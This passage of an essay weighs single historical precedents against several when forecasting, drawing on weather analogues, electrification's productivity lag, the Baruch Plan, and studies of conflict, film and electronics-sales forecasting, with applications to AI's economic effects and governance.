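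A longer record wouldn't have helped him much. The meteorologist Van den Dool calculated in 1994 that two states matching across the Northern Hemisphere to within measurement error would take about 10³⁰ years to appear, roughly 10²⁰ times the age of the universe. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, explain why. If a system varies independently in D ways, the number of past states needed to find one within a distance ε of the present is roughly

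M ≈ (L/ε)^D

where L is the system's typical range of variation. To match the present to within a tenth of that range, a forecaster needs about a thousand past states if D is 3 and ten billion if D is 10.

Cecconi and colleagues argue that weather analogues fail mainly because someone who has only past cases runs out of good matches. This would happen even without chaos, the tendency of small differences to grow. People often blame chaos for the failure, but Cecconi and colleagues argue that it is the main obstacle only for someone who knows the laws governing the system.

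Meteorologists have responded by describing the weather with fewer numbers and using more analogues. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, report that using a few tens of analogues has become standard, and explain the choice as a trade of some added bias for less variance. They also work out how quickly the matches get worse. With L past states (L is now the size of the record) in a system of dimension d, the average distance to the kth closest is approximately

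distance ≈ (k/L)^(1/d)

The fortieth closest match is about twice as far away as the tenth if d is 2, but only 15% further away if d is 10. In a system that varies in many ways, the closest cases are all nearly the same distance away and none is very close, so a forecaster who averages forty of them loses little similarity and removes most of the noise.

This weakens the case for relying on a single historical precedent, because a thorough description of a technology might include dozens of features. The more of them a historian tries to match, the more distant every precedent becomes, and the less the closest one stands out. She could answer that only a few of these features affect the lag in productivity, but it is hard to tell which ones from a single case in which all of them were present.

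Tides are a case where few features matter. Water moves in countless small eddies, but the level in a harbour depends mainly on the regular motions of the moon and sun. Nineteenth-century forecasters could predict it well from ten or twenty cycles fitted to the harbour's past record, and later studies of tidal data put the effective dimension at three or four. Cecconi and colleagues simulated a system with large, slow components and small, fast ones. The whole system had an effective dimension of about ten, but its slow part had about three, so matches that were poor overall could still be good enough to forecast the slow part.

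An economy's response to a new technology over several decades may be slow and coarse in this sense. If so, loosely similar precedents could predict roughly how many decades the response takes, even if they can't predict which industries will benefit first. This is untested, because nobody has enough economic histories to measure the effective dimension.

Climate records are closer in size to the list of technologies. In the autumn of 2014, forecasters were trying to predict whether El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, would develop that winter. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014) compares the previous thirteen months of sea temperatures with those in every year since 1950, giving more weight to recent months, and picks out the six most similar years. Three led to El Niño and three did not. Sea temperatures the following January ranged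 from 0.3°C below normal to 1.4°C above.

Anyone who had used only the closest year would have got a definite answer without seeing that equally plausible precedents disagreed. But using all six years didn't help much either, because they varied only somewhat less than randomly chosen years would have, and more than the best models' forecasts. About sixty years of good observations contain too few close matches. Forecasters had largely given up analogue systems over the previous two decades because models of the ocean and atmosphere did better. Economists can't make the same switch, because they have no comparably tested model of how AI will affect productivity.

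### Twenty technologies and an unknown σ

The studies of earnings and weather both support using a few dozen cases rather than one, but this may not carry over to AI, because they draw on so many records that even the fortieth or ninetieth closest case is still fairly similar. A forecaster with only twenty technologies to choose from has no fortieth case, and the tenth may already be as unlike AI as the bicycle is. This is a much weaker objection to using two or three precedents instead of one than to using ninety, since the second and third cases reduce noise the most.

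Easton and colleagues could also measure their errors. Thousands of companies publish their earnings every year, so a poor choice of k soon becomes visible. The forecaster with twenty technologies would get only twenty errors from cross-validation, and he can't observe how far their lags differ from AI's until AI's lag is known.

He can't estimate σ well either. If ten lags have a standard deviation of ten years, a 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 7 to 18 years, assuming the lags follow a bell curve. In the worked example the two methods tied when σ was 8.2 years, which is inside that interval, so ten cases couldn't settle which method was better even if he knew all the biases. The problem is worse in practice because some of the spread in the lags comes from relevant differences between the technologies, so it overstates the noise.

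The student of electrification has no estimate of σ. If she forecasts from her one case, she assumes that its lag would have been about the same had history run again. She may be able to defend that assumption by explaining what caused the delay, for instance by showing that owners had to rebuild their factories before electric motors paid off and that no likely accident would have let them skip it. She would have to rely on her account of how electrification worked, because she can't tell from the length of a single lag how much luck affected it.

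## What can a close study of one precedent show?

Someone studying electrification can't learn from one lag how long such lags usually are. But a single case can settle some questions about AI that aren't about frequency, most easily whether something is possible at all. Rosenthal and Stern, in a passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, note that the greatest secret about the atomic bomb was that anyone could make one, and that Hiroshima revealed it. People likewise cite the evolution of human intelligence as proof that general intelligence can exist.

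One case can also refute a universal claim, as a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) gives the example of a coin and a feather that fall at the same speed in a vacuum tube. This demonstration refuted Aristotle's view that heavier things fall faster, without a random sample of falling objects. Flyvbjerg found his own counterexample in the Danish city of Aalborg. He had learned at university that businesses compete in free markets, but he found local business leaders making secret deals with politicians to block competition.

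Few claims about technology or politics are as strict as Aristotle's, though. An economist who thinks markets are usually competitive can accept Aalborg as an exception, and she can't learn from that one case how many other exceptions there are.

### Crucial cases

A well-chosen case can still be strong evidence about a tendency. Harry Eckstein, an American political scientist, argued in 1975 that case studies are most valuable for testing theories, if the researcher picks a *crucial case*. In a "most likely" case, the theory should hold if it holds anywhere, so a failure counts heavily against it. John Goldthorpe and colleagues used this approach in the 1960s to test the idea that well-paid workers stop seeing themselves as working class. They chose Luton, a prosperous English town where the idea was most likely to hold, and found a separate working-class culture even there.

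In a "least likely" case, conditions are so unfavourable to a theory that if it still holds, the case is strong evidence for it. Robert Michels, for example, thought that a few leaders end up controlling any organisation. He studied one with strong democratic ideals and found that a few leaders controlled it too.

Finding oligarchy in a strongly democratic organisation is better evidence for Michels's theory than finding it in an ordinary one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that if Michels is right, any organisation has a 95% chance of being an oligarchy. If he is wrong, an ordinary organisation still has a 60% chance, but a strongly democratic one has only a 10% chance. Someone who starts at even odds and finds an ordinary oligarchy should raise her confidence in the theory to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. If she finds oligarchy in the democratic organisation instead, her confidence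 should rise to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or 90%. She would need to find about five independent ordinary oligarchies to reach the same confidence.

All of the extra strength comes from the 10%, which she has to know before she starts. Flyvbjerg admits he got this wrong in Aalborg. He chose the city because rational planning was unusually strong there, and he reasoned that if powerful interests could override planning in Aalborg, they could do it anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the research, he realised that Aalborg's Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also much stronger than its counterparts elsewhere, so its victories over the planners were weak evidence about ordinary towns. A researcher can't tell that a case is crucial without knowing roughly how it compares with others, so even this use of a single case depends on some knowledge of a reference class.

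### Many observations within one case

The error formulas for close and distant precedents treated each case as a single number. But a historian has hundreds of facts about her case and can use them to test her explanation of it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to value case studies for this reason. In a book he co-wrote in 1966, he had claimed they had "almost no scientific value". By 1975 he was arguing that a theory about one feature of a society also leads to predictions about dozens of others, and that a careful researcher drops the theory unless most of those predictions turn out to be true.

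Flyvbjerg adds that people who do in-depth case studies typically report having to give up their initial views. This is evidence against the charge that case studies confirm what the researcher already thinks, but it is weak because the reports come from the researchers themselves.

He published this defence in the same year as his guide to reference class forecasting. The two positions are compatible because he uses individual cases to test claims and understand causes, and doubts that social science can produce predictive theories. To forecast what a railway will cost, he looks at the costs of many earlier railways. He also attributes expertise to close knowledge of several thousand cases, which is a good reason to study cases in depth but hardly a reason to rely on a single precedent.

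### Why electric motors took forty years

The economic historian Paul David used electrification to explain a puzzle about computers. By the late 1980s computers were spreading quickly through the American economy, yet productivity growth had slowed. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David pointed out that electric motors had also taken decades to show results. Edison built his first power stations in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. But in 1899 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

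In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft that drove all the machines through belts. Many owners who bought electric motors used each one to turn a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This "group drive" left the building and the order of work much as they were. The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of production, and workers could change one section without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same capital and labour.

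Owners had good reason to wait, since their old plants still worked and weren't worth scrapping. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), regional utilities made electricity much cheaper from about 1914–17, and in the 1920s good conditions for investment led firms to build new factories designed for it. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. In the 1920s, manufacturing output grew over 5% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, up from less than 1% a year over about the previous three decades. Recording only the lag of about forty years would miss this order of events.

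The explanation also passes some of the kinds of tests Campbell had in mind. If electrification caused the surge, the surge should appear across manufacturing, and it appeared in 13 of 14 industry groups. If unit drive saved capital, the ratio of capital to output should have fallen. It fell in 15 of 17 groups, and capital productivity rose more in industries that had electrified more.

But these industries all belonged to one country in one decade, so they shared its particular circumstances. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and the hourly wage of industrial labour was 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. David and Wright think the surge came from high wages and electrification together. The differences between industries help separate their effects, but they can't show how large the surge would have been without the jump in wages.

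Britain provides some evidence on this. Its economy did badly in the 1920s, yet capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose too, from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9%, a much smaller surge than America's. David and Wright suggest that differences in schooling and management may explain part of the gap. Once British factories started switching to electricity, they did so faster, because they could use what American factories had learned. So the best evidence about how much the lag can vary came from adding a second case.

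### From dynamos to AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, early adoption, and the slow adaptation of organisations and laws. Electrification is their model for the last stage. They say their thesis doesn't depend on AI models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers persuaded by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 may have misunderstood the thesis.

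The difference between buying a technology and reorganising around it probably carries over to AI. A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same hours, fees and review process resembles a factory that adopted group drive. Its old procedures still work, as the steam factories did, so it has little reason to replace them quickly.

We can be much less sure how long the delay will be. Factories had to wait for power stations and new buildings, while most firms can use AI through computers and networks they already have. AI may also be able to do some of the work of reorganising a firm, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. That would shorten the delay, but firms adopting AI may lack the rising wages and supply of suitably schooled workers that helped American factories in the 1920s. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects more broadly that even if AI's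 effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies.

David and Wright had already warned against reading too much into the comparison with computers. They thought electrification could show that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that productivity had to surge, or when, because that depended on decisions people had yet to make. On this view, electrification refutes the argument that AI won't matter because firms have adopted it and productivity has barely moved, but it gives little support to a forecast of "decades".

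Early estimates of AI's effects were small. In slides hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan quotes estimates that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, and that this raises labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that people are about 25% more productive in the hours when they use AI.

In figures from 2026, AI use grew faster than its results. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating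 profit stayed at 37%. There was a similar gap in software, where Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

This is roughly what one would expect if firms were still at the stage of group drive, or if AI were less useful than its buyers hoped. The electrification story suggests a way to tell these explanations apart, because it implies that the largest gains should go to firms that redesign their work around AI. If those firms do no better than the ones that just buy subscriptions, that would be evidence against the analogy.

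### The Baruch Plan

People also use single precedents to ask how governments might control AI. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study attempts to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium mines, refine the material and run its own reactors. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* adds that the United States was to give up its bombs once these controls were in place. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the UN in June. The Soviet Union made a rival proposal the same month, and the two sides never agreed.

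The episode shows that governments can seriously consider such a radical scheme. Zaidi and Dafoe find that even sceptics supported it, though often briefly or cynically. Secrecy may have harmed the effort. Scientists gave the proposals credibility but needed political skill to have much influence, and policymakers mostly muddled through. The plan was a single attempt, made at the start of the Cold War, so it can't show how likely international control of AI is to fail.

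Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between nuclear technology and AI, which AI Safety Fundamentals reprints. States controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, while private companies build most AI. Inspectors can detect nuclear tests more easily than AI development. Support for the 1946 proposals came partly from a terrible war and the sight of two destroyed cities. AI may not cause such visible harm before governments have to act, in which case the lesson about broad support may not carry over at all.

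### Precedents that misled

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied these decisions in *Analogies at War* (1992). Officials compared Vietnam with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, the Korean War and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, and Khong argues that Korea influenced them most. American troops had saved South Korea from a communist invasion, which suggested that intervention could work again. But China had entered that war when American forces approached its border, and Khong uses this to explain why Johnson escalated gradually instead of attacking the North with full force.

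US regulators could learn little from Milford Haven's short record when they approved the Eastport refinery. A port that has gone fifteen years without a major spill could still have a yearly risk of 18%, because a port with that risk has a 5% chance of going that long without one. Eastport also had its own dangers, which a Welsh port's record could not reveal. Its only licensed pilot said he knew of no port between New Brunswick and Puerto Rico with such difficult currents, according to *Pittston Oil Refinery*, a page by NRCM, an environmental group that opposed the project.

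In August 1982 a federal appeals court threw out the agency's decision to issue a permit and sent the case back for further work under the Endangered Species Act, as ELR's *Roosevelt Campobello Int'l Park Comm'n v. EPA* (1982) records. The company never built the refinery, so nobody found out whether Eastport would have been safe. The later spill near Milford Haven discredited the model port, but for Eastport it was only one more piece of evidence from a different harbour.

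Stories like these can't show how often single precedents mislead, because people investigate analogies after disasters and rarely after decisions that went well.

### Listing likenesses and differences

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before using a precedent, decision makers should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Then they should list how the precedent resembles the present case and how it differs. An official who did this for Eastport would at least have had to write down the currents.

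George Ball, the under secretary of state, had already done something similar in October 1964, when he wrote a memorandum explaining how South Vietnam differed from Korea. In Korea the United States had a UN mandate and a stable government to defend, and the enemy had openly invaded, whereas South Vietnam had an unstable government and faced an insurgency. His list was sound, but his colleagues still went to war. Ball preferred the analogy with the French defeat, so he too relied heavily on one precedent.

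Green and Armstrong's experiment on forecasting real conflicts is the closest thing to a test of the remedy. They searched the literature and wrote to several hundred researchers, but found no earlier evidence on structured ways of using analogies. They asked experts to think of precedents, list similarities and differences, and rate how similar each precedent was. Forecasts based on these analogies were more accurate than forecasts from unaided judgement. But the procedure also encouraged experts to think of several precedents, and a fixed rule turned their ratings into a forecast, so the result doesn't show whether the lists helped. A direct test would give two groups the same single precedent and ask only one group to list similarities and differences before forecasting.

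## Do several analogies forecast better than one?

Green and Armstrong's experiment is more informative about the number of precedents than about lists of likenesses, because some of their experts thought of only one precedent and others thought of several. The results therefore give some idea of whether the extra precedents led to better forecasts.

### Eight disguised conflicts

Their procedure, *structured analogies*, relies on experts to remember and compare precedents but not to make the forecast. It has five steps:

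1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target, if possible with a list of outcomes it could have.
2. The administrator recruits people who probably know of similar situations, ideally at least five of them.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as she can.
4. She lists how each one resembles the target and differs from it, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and marks which of the listed outcomes is closest to what happened in it.
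5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule. Green and Armstrong's rule was to take the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar.

They tried this on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that experts wouldn't recognise them. In one, members of an artists' union occupied a major gallery and demanded money from their government. In another, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. The others included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a threatened strike by professional athletes. Each description was at most two pages long and listed three to six possible outcomes. The researchers found their experts through email lists and excluded eight responses from people who had identified the real case.

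Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Structured analogies did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right 73% of the time and structured analogies 57%. Nearly everyone was wrong about the takeover with either method.

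Experts who recalled two or more analogies made forecasts that were 56% accurate, compared with 38% for those who recalled only one. Accuracy was 60% when an expert had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one, though only 23 forecasts met both conditions. Green and Armstrong reported the same 32%, 46% and 60% when they published the study in 2007. The 38% and 56% come from their 2004 working paper.

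### Why the closest analogy beat the vote

Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of using all 210 analogies instead of only each expert's top-rated one. One counted how many analogies pointed to each outcome, and another added up their similarity ratings. All four were right 39–40% of the time, compared with 46% for the top-rated analogy. So although experts who had more analogies forecast better, using all the analogies made the forecasts less accurate.

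These results are compatible because the top-rated rule uses only one analogy per forecast, except to break ties. An expert who recalled four precedents usually contributed only the best match. The other three may have helped by giving her more to choose from.

Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose a dispute has three possible outcomes. A close analogy points to the right outcome 60% of the time, while a loose analogy does no better than guessing. Half of the analogies that come to mind are close, and experts can tell which. An expert who recalls one analogy will then be right 47% of the time. An expert who recalls three has an 87.5% chance that at least one of them is close. If she uses the best of them, she will be right 57% of the time. If she lets all three vote and breaks ties at random, she will be right 52% of the time, because loose analogies sometimes outvote close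 ones.

One completed questionnaire about the takeover shows the problem with voting. The expert listed a bank takeover, a merger of government agencies and a merger of facilities, and rated their similarity 8, 4 and 3. Each pointed to a different outcome, so a vote would have been a three-way tie. The rule instead used the outcome of the bank takeover, which had the highest rating.

All this assumes that experts can tell close analogies from loose ones. The top-rated rule's advantage suggests that they can, to some extent. Green and Armstrong chose that rule before testing its accuracy, so they didn't pick it because it did best of the five. But the gap is only about six percentage points across eight conflicts, and Green and Armstrong report no statistical test of it. Beating four other rules is also little stronger evidence than beating one, since they all used the same analogies.

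Experts were worse at turning their analogies into forecasts than at rating them. When asked for their own predictions after filling in the questionnaire, they were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted her analogies. Only 25% of these predictions were correct, while the rule would have been right in 45% of the same cases.

### Better analogies or better experts?

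The analogies may explain little of the gap between 38% and 56%. Someone who can think of three similar disputes probably knows more about disputes or took more care with the questionnaire, and might have forecast better with any method.

Professional experience doesn't explain the gap. Experts with five or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than those with less, and so did those who rated themselves more experienced with similar conflicts. Differences in difficulty between conflicts don't fully explain it either, because Green and Armstrong calculated accuracy within each conflict before averaging. But this left only four to ten forecasts per group for each conflict, and experts with a single analogy did better in two of the eight conflicts.

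The comparison with unaided judgement has a similar weakness. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to methods at random, which they thought unnecessary because they wanted expertise rather than a representative sample. But random assignment is meant to make the groups alike, and that matters even when everyone is an expert. The structured questionnaire took more work and fewer people returned it, so those who did may have been unusually keen.

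Experts who tried to think of analogies and couldn't made 44 of the forecasts. Green and Armstrong counted these as unaided judgement, which they point out favoured the unaided group, because these forecasts were somewhat more accurate than the rest of that group's. But anyone who uses structured analogies will also meet experts who can't think of any. Counting the 44 forecasts under structured analogies lowers that method's accuracy to about 42%, which is still clearly better than unaided judgement.

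A better test of whether more analogies improve forecasts would compare forecasts by the same expert. Researchers could ask each expert for several analogies, then compare forecasts based on the first analogy listed with forecasts based on the one the expert rated highest. If the first did just as well, it would mean that good experts list more analogies, but the extra analogies don't improve their forecasts.

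Some of the results support knowing one case well. Forecasts were right 49% of the time when the expert or someone close to her had lived through the analogy behind them, compared with 37% when she knew the case only from other accounts. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Green and Armstrong don't report how experts did with a single analogy they knew at first hand, the closest thing in their data to a deep single analogy. Nobody who forecasts the effects of AI today has first-hand experience of managing a factory while it switched to electric motors.

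Other tests are scattered. Before this study, McIntyre, Achabal and Miller had used a related procedure called case-based reasoning to forecast the sales of two products during promotions. Green and Armstrong note that its forecasts were no more accurate than an expert buyer's. Nikolopoulos and co-authors studied structured analogies for special events in 2015, and *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies* considers how people with moderate expertise might use them to forecast the effects of government policies. Such people are worth studying because years of experience helped Green and Armstrong's experts so little.

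### A film studio with one analogy

Lovallo and colleagues compared a reference class with a few precedents familiar to the decision maker, which is closer to the choice between many loose cases and a few close ones. They studied private equity, the business of buying companies or stakes in them to sell later at a profit, and found that a reference class of investments did better than the few familiar analogies.

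McKinsey's *Taking the "outside view"* describes an exercise of this kind, possibly the same one. A group at a private-equity company forecast the return on a current investment by tracing the steps it would have to go through. Their median forecast was about 50%. They then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones, including each category's average return. Their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments, which must therefore have been below about 25%.

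McKinsey doesn't give the return the investment eventually earned, so its figures show only that the group, before using a reference class, expected far more than the record of similar deals would justify. The first forecast was also an inside view, not an analogy, so the figures don't show how much a reference class improves on two or three familiar deals.

Lovallo and colleagues' second study forecast the box-office revenue of films. In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo explains that people looked at a film's poster and a one- or two-line description, then rated the film's similarity to 40 others that the researchers had chosen for their genre, actors and story line. The researchers added these ratings to the usual predictors, such as the film's budget and whether it was an action film. The method resembles similarity weighting, and it produced better forecasts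 than regression models. Lovallo puts its average error at 25%.

He took the results to the head of a film studio, who said his own forecasts were off by 100% on average. For example, a film he expected to make $100 million might make $50 million or $150 million. That is an error of 50% of the forecast, so the comparison with 25% is loose. The studio head usually forecast from one earlier film and had never used more than two.

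Lovallo offered to forecast the studio's next films and charge only if the forecasts helped. The studio head declined. He expected to hold the job for only a few years, and he didn't want there to be evidence that he should have chosen differently.

Lovallo and colleagues showed that judgements of similarity to 40 films add something to the standard predictors. They did not test the studio head's method of using a single film, at least not in this comparison. Films are also an easy subject for this kind of work, because there are many of them and good public records of their takings.

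### Borrowing the shape of a sales curve

A company about to launch a product needs more than a single number. It wants to know how sales will rise and fall over several years, so that it can decide how many factories to build. Many forecasters use a model that Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published in 1969:

dY/dt = p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y)

Y is the number of people who have bought the product so far and m is the number who eventually will, so m − Y people have yet to buy. The left-hand side is the rate at which new people buy. In the first term, p is the *coefficient of innovation*, the share of the remaining people who buy in each period regardless of what anyone else does. In the second term, q is the *coefficient of imitation*, which measures how strongly people respond to others who already own the product. Its effect grows with Y/m, the share of eventual buyers who have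 already bought.

Suppose a million people will eventually buy, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4. Counting in yearly steps, 2%, or 20,000 people, buy in the first year. In the second year, 980,000 people remain. Of these, 2%, or 19,600, buy through innovation, and 0.4 × 0.02 × 980,000 = 7,840 buy through imitation, for a total of 27,440. Sales grow as more owners attract more imitators, then decline as fewer people are left to buy.

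In the continuous version of the model, these sales peak after about seven years at 110,000 a year. If q is 0.8 instead, they peak after four and a half years at 210,000 a year. So a manager who gets q wrong by a factor of two may build only half the capacity the company needs.

Before the launch there are no sales from which to estimate p and q. *Guessing by analogy* takes them from an earlier product that seems similar, and m from another source, such as a customer survey. In the best-known case, Bass and three co-authors wanted to forecast American satellite television subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. They asked managers whether the pattern would look more like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. Cable was a single analogy, and only for the shape of the curve, since its record had no bearing on how many people would eventually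 want a satellite dish.

The forecast did well, but Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) point out in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products* that only five later observations were available to test it. An earlier proposal to combine several analogies was tested against only two observations, and a forecast for high-definition television against none. Goodwin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that managers may pick analogies because they are recent, easy to remember or superficially similar. People often stick with their first choice even after someone shows them a better one.

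### Twenty-one electronic products

Goodwin and colleagues ran a much larger test, using annual American sales figures for consumer electronics going back to 1946. Their possible precedents were 23 products launched before 1995, including black-and-white television, fax machines and camcorders. The targets were 21 later products, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. To imitate a real forecast, they estimated p and q for each precedent using only its sales up to 1995.

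For every method, they took the eventual size of each target's market from a curve fitted to the target's own later sales, which no forecaster could have seen. The methods' errors are therefore probably smaller than a company would get in practice.

They measured error as the average yearly miss, as a percentage of the product's average annual sales. A forecast that is off by half a million units a year has an error of 50% if the product sells a million a year on average. With different numbers of precedents, the errors were:

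| Precedents averaged | How they were chosen | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At random | 69.3% |
| 1 | Most similar | 64.9% |
| 3 | Most similar | 59.4% |
| 5 | Most similar | 53.4% |
| 23 | All available | 53.3% |

The measure of similarity used 13 characteristics, such as whether the product was portable, whether a substitute threatened it, and how many days someone on an average income had to work to afford it. Forecasts based on the most similar product were, surprisingly, only about four percentage points better than those based on a random one, a gap too small to rule out chance. Using the five most similar products instead of just the most similar one reduced the error by more than eleven points.

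Goodwin and colleagues also drew a thousand random sets of precedents at each size from 1 to 22. The forecast error fell quickly up to five or six precedents and barely changed after that. This is roughly the pattern expected if averaging works by cancelling noise, because averaging five independent cases removes 80% of the noise variance. The researchers found no strong evidence that five carefully chosen products gave better forecasts than five random ones.

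Averaging the five most similar earlier products gave a better forecast than using the single most similar one for 15 of the 21 target products. The improvement was most striking for DVD players, where the error fell from 113% to just under 16%. For digital cameras, the single product did slightly better, with an error of 60% against 67%. Both methods missed by more than 160% for personal video recorders.

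In principle, single precedents could have forecast much better than averaging. For each target, Goodwin and colleagues found the earlier product that would have given the most accurate forecast. Using these products would have given an average error of 30.1%, compared with 53% from averaging. Some of that advantage is luck, since one of 23 products is likely to fit any curve fairly well by accident. But if anyone could choose the product in advance well enough to keep even a good part of the advantage, one precedent would beat many. The 13 characteristics were of little help in choosing it. A marketing historian with a sound theory of why people buy gadgets might do better, though nobody has tested one in this way.

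### Errors that averaging didn't remove

An error of about 50% is large, although an older survey of 16 firms, cited by Goodwin and colleagues, found that companies' own forecasts for new consumer products were off by an average of 49%. Some of the 50% error came from the Bass model itself, since even a curve fitted to a product's own sales was off by 13.7%.

A more serious problem was that products launched after 1995 caught on faster. After allowing for differences in the length of the sales records, their q was higher by 0.485 on average, from a baseline of about 0.45. The internet may have made word of mouth more powerful, or prices may have fallen faster than before. Most of the precedents caught on more slowly than the targets, so averaging them couldn't correct the error. Goodwin and colleagues also used regression to predict q from a product's characteristics. These estimates were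 too low by 0.26 on average, and the resulting sales forecasts were about as accurate as those from averaging five precedents.

The forecaster's list of twenty technologies could have the same fault if firms now adopt new technology faster than they did a century ago. Goodwin and colleagues suggest using recent products, despite their short records, or adjusting the data from older ones for the trend.

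Choosing precedents from the same category didn't solve the problem either. Other researchers had published values of p and q for many consumer electronics products, but forecasts based on the averages of two such lists had errors of 103% and 69%. Goodwin and colleagues then examined 54 products from five groups, including farm equipment, medical equipment and consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date and a few other factors, they found no significant difference in p or q between the groups. Sales of a new consumer electronics product may therefore spread as much like sales of farm equipment as like sales of other electronics.

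The study also left out precedents with fewer than five years of sales, so its curves come mostly from products that survived. A forecaster can't use them to learn whether a product will fail. A later review, *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014), reports that sales of "really new" consumer durables take ten years on average to take off. The Bass curve doesn't include this waiting period, and Bass advised against using his model until adoption had reached 1–3% of its peak level. A company can't predict when sales will take off by borrowing p and q from another product, or from five.

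### Choosing and averaging

| Study | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Armstrong, conflicts | Experts with one analogy against experts with two or more | 38% against 56% correct | Recall may be a sign of a better expert |
| Green and Armstrong, conflicts | Top-rated analogy against all analogies pooled | 46% against 39–40% correct | Small gap, eight conflicts |
| Lovallo and colleagues, private equity | A few familiar analogies against a reference class | Reference class did better | McKinsey's figures show optimism, not accuracy |
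| Lovallo and colleagues, films | Regression against a method that adds similarity to 40 films | Similarity method did better, with an error of about 25% | No test of a single film |
| Goodwin and colleagues, electronics | Most similar product against the five most similar | Error of 64.9% against 53.4% | Market size taken from later sales |

The electronics study is the best evidence that several precedents forecast better than one, because it changed only the number of precedents. The private-equity study supports the same conclusion. The conflict study does too, but less convincingly, since different experts supplied the single and multiple analogies.

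The studies disagree about what to do with several precedents. Averaging them worked for electronics, but in the conflicts it was better to use only the closest one. This may be partly because the studies forecast different kinds of outcome. If one earlier product caught on faster than the new one will and another more slowly, their average may be close to the truth. A takeover that fails and one that succeeds at a higher price have no useful average, so a forecaster can only choose the most common outcome among the precedents. The experts in the conflict study may also have judged similarity better than a formula with 13 characteristics can.

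AI raises both kinds of question. The lag before AI raises productivity is a number, so the student of electrification would probably forecast better by averaging her lag with those of four or five other technologies, preferably including some recent ones. Whether governments will agree to control AI is more like the dispute over the dam. For that kind of question, the conflict results favour collecting several precedents and then relying on the closest, though a gap of six percentage points in eight conflicts is weak evidence.

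## Do forecasters with one big idea do worse?

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for about two decades, and found that experts who explained events with one big idea were less accurate than those who drew on many. His study was much larger than Green and Armstrong's work on disputes or Goodwin's on electronic products, which give some evidence about how many precedents to use, but it compared forecasters instead of precedents. Tetlock didn't measure whether experts relied on one precedent, which is different from having one big idea, so his finding isn't direct evidence against the student of electrification, who has one big precedent.

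### Two decades of political forecasts

Tetlock published the study as a book, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. The experts gave probabilities for events inside and outside their fields. They often had to divide the probability among something getting better, staying the same and getting worse.

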